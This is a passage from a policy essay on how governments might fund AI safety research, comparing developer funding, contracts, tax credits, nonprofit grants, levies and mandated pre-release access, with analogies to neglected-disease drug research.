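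### Matching the funding to the research

Choosing a route for each kind of research makes more sense than using one for everything. The matches below are inferences from the evidence, not a published proposal.

| Research | Example | Most suitable funding |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the product | Making a model follow instructions reliably | The developer's own money |
| Only an insider can do | Trying a safer training method on an unreleased model | A contract or a narrow tax credit |
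| May embarrass the developer | Checking whether a company's monitors work | Grants to nonprofits, with guaranteed access |
| Useful to every developer | Shared tests and basic theory | Grants to nonprofits and universities |

Developers will pay for most research that improves their products, so subsidizing it would mainly waste money. VoxEU reports that tax incentives increased the development of products and processes almost twice as much as they increased research, and that direct funding was better for research without an immediate commercial use.

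OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do safety work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. This is probably right, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so. A contract would let the government specify the experiment and pay its full cost, as a PDP does when it pays a firm for a safety study. A House bill to fund safety research might allow something like this, since Congress.wiki's summary lists technology developers as well as researchers as potential grant recipients.

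If Congress prefers a credit for this work, it should keep the list of qualifying experiments short and have technical experts help run the scheme. Appelt and colleagues found that the share of eligible firms claiming relief was about 12 percentage points higher where an innovation agency helped administer it, and 8 points higher where loss-making firms could receive cash. These are correlations, but both features make sense for AI developers. Paying only for increases in spending is a harder choice, because *Impacts of R&D Tax Incentives* cites evidence that this produces more new research per dollar, but Appelt and colleagues found that firms were 9 points less likely to claim such relief.

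Independence matters most for research that could embarrass a developer. Good companies examine their own failures, but outsiders have little reason to trust them when they report reassuring results. A tax credit would not have brought the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring to public attention.

Shared tests and theory most resemble the work PDPs do, because everyone benefits from them and no single developer has much reason to fund them. Developers may also distrust a test that a rival designed. The Alignment Project has funded economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how incentives and rules could keep AI systems under control, and scientists at Stanford who want to make the results of training more predictable. OpenAI accepts that companies have no special advantage in much of this exploratory work. Delaney and Guest argue in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important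 Gaps* that governments and philanthropists should fill such gaps.

### Combining companies and nonprofits

The drug record suggests that companies and public bodies can do better together than apart. Moran judged that three of the eight neglected-disease projects that companies carried out with WHO's research programme had a major impact on health in poor countries, a better record than companies had alone. The sample is small, and the programme may have joined the most promising projects, but the results support looking for designs that use both companies and public bodies.

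A government could make a developer's own subsidy conditional on giving independent evaluators access to its models. This would be better than withholding funding for an evaluation until the developer agreed to open its models, which would let the developer cut off a critic's income by refusing. Congress could add the access requirement to the conditions that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for its credit. A rich developer might give up a small credit, so the condition would be stronger on a large subsidy, such as the one OpenAI wants for data centres. The government could also attach the condition to its purchasing. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies that lead on safety priority in federal procurement and faster security clearances. A requirement to admit evaluators is not part of that proposal but would fit well with it.

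Britain's tax relief for malaria research covered companies' gifts to charities and universities until 2008. A similar credit for AI safety would avoid many of the problems with defining and auditing research, because a tax inspector would only need to see a receipt from an approved fund. A 25 percent credit on a developer's $10 million gift would cost the government $2.5 million. Even if only 30 percent of the gifts were new, each public dollar would bring in $1.20 of new money for independent research.

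The fund would have to keep donors from influencing its decisions. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the project's £27 million total, and says that the gift does not influence which research the project selects. That arrangement is a good model. However, OpenAI gave the money without a special tax credit, so a credit would subsidize some gifts that donors would have made anyway. METR, which refuses money from AI developers, might also refuse grants from a fund that depended on their donations.

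**Levies.** A compulsory charge is better for independence because a developer cannot withdraw it after a bad review. Recapturing tax benefits, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose, would punish the right companies, but the income would be unpredictable and would stop if every developer met the standard. A small levy on all frontier developers would provide steadier income. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue is $68 billion, so a 0.1 percent levy would raise $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, nearly as much as METR's total new commitments in 2026. Developers would no doubt lobby against it, and the government would still have to choose which nonprofits to fund.

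**Access required by law.** In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed what would be the first federal requirement for pre-release access to frontier models, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The same package includes a new tax regime for AI data centres, which could help pay for evaluators, although that is speculation.

A legal right of access would address the biggest difference between AI and drugs, which is that AI companies can refuse access even to well-funded nonprofits. This right would help nonprofits only if the law extended it to them or the government hired them to do the testing. They would also need the right to publish their findings. The law could still protect details that would help competitors or attackers, and an official outside the company could decide which details qualify.
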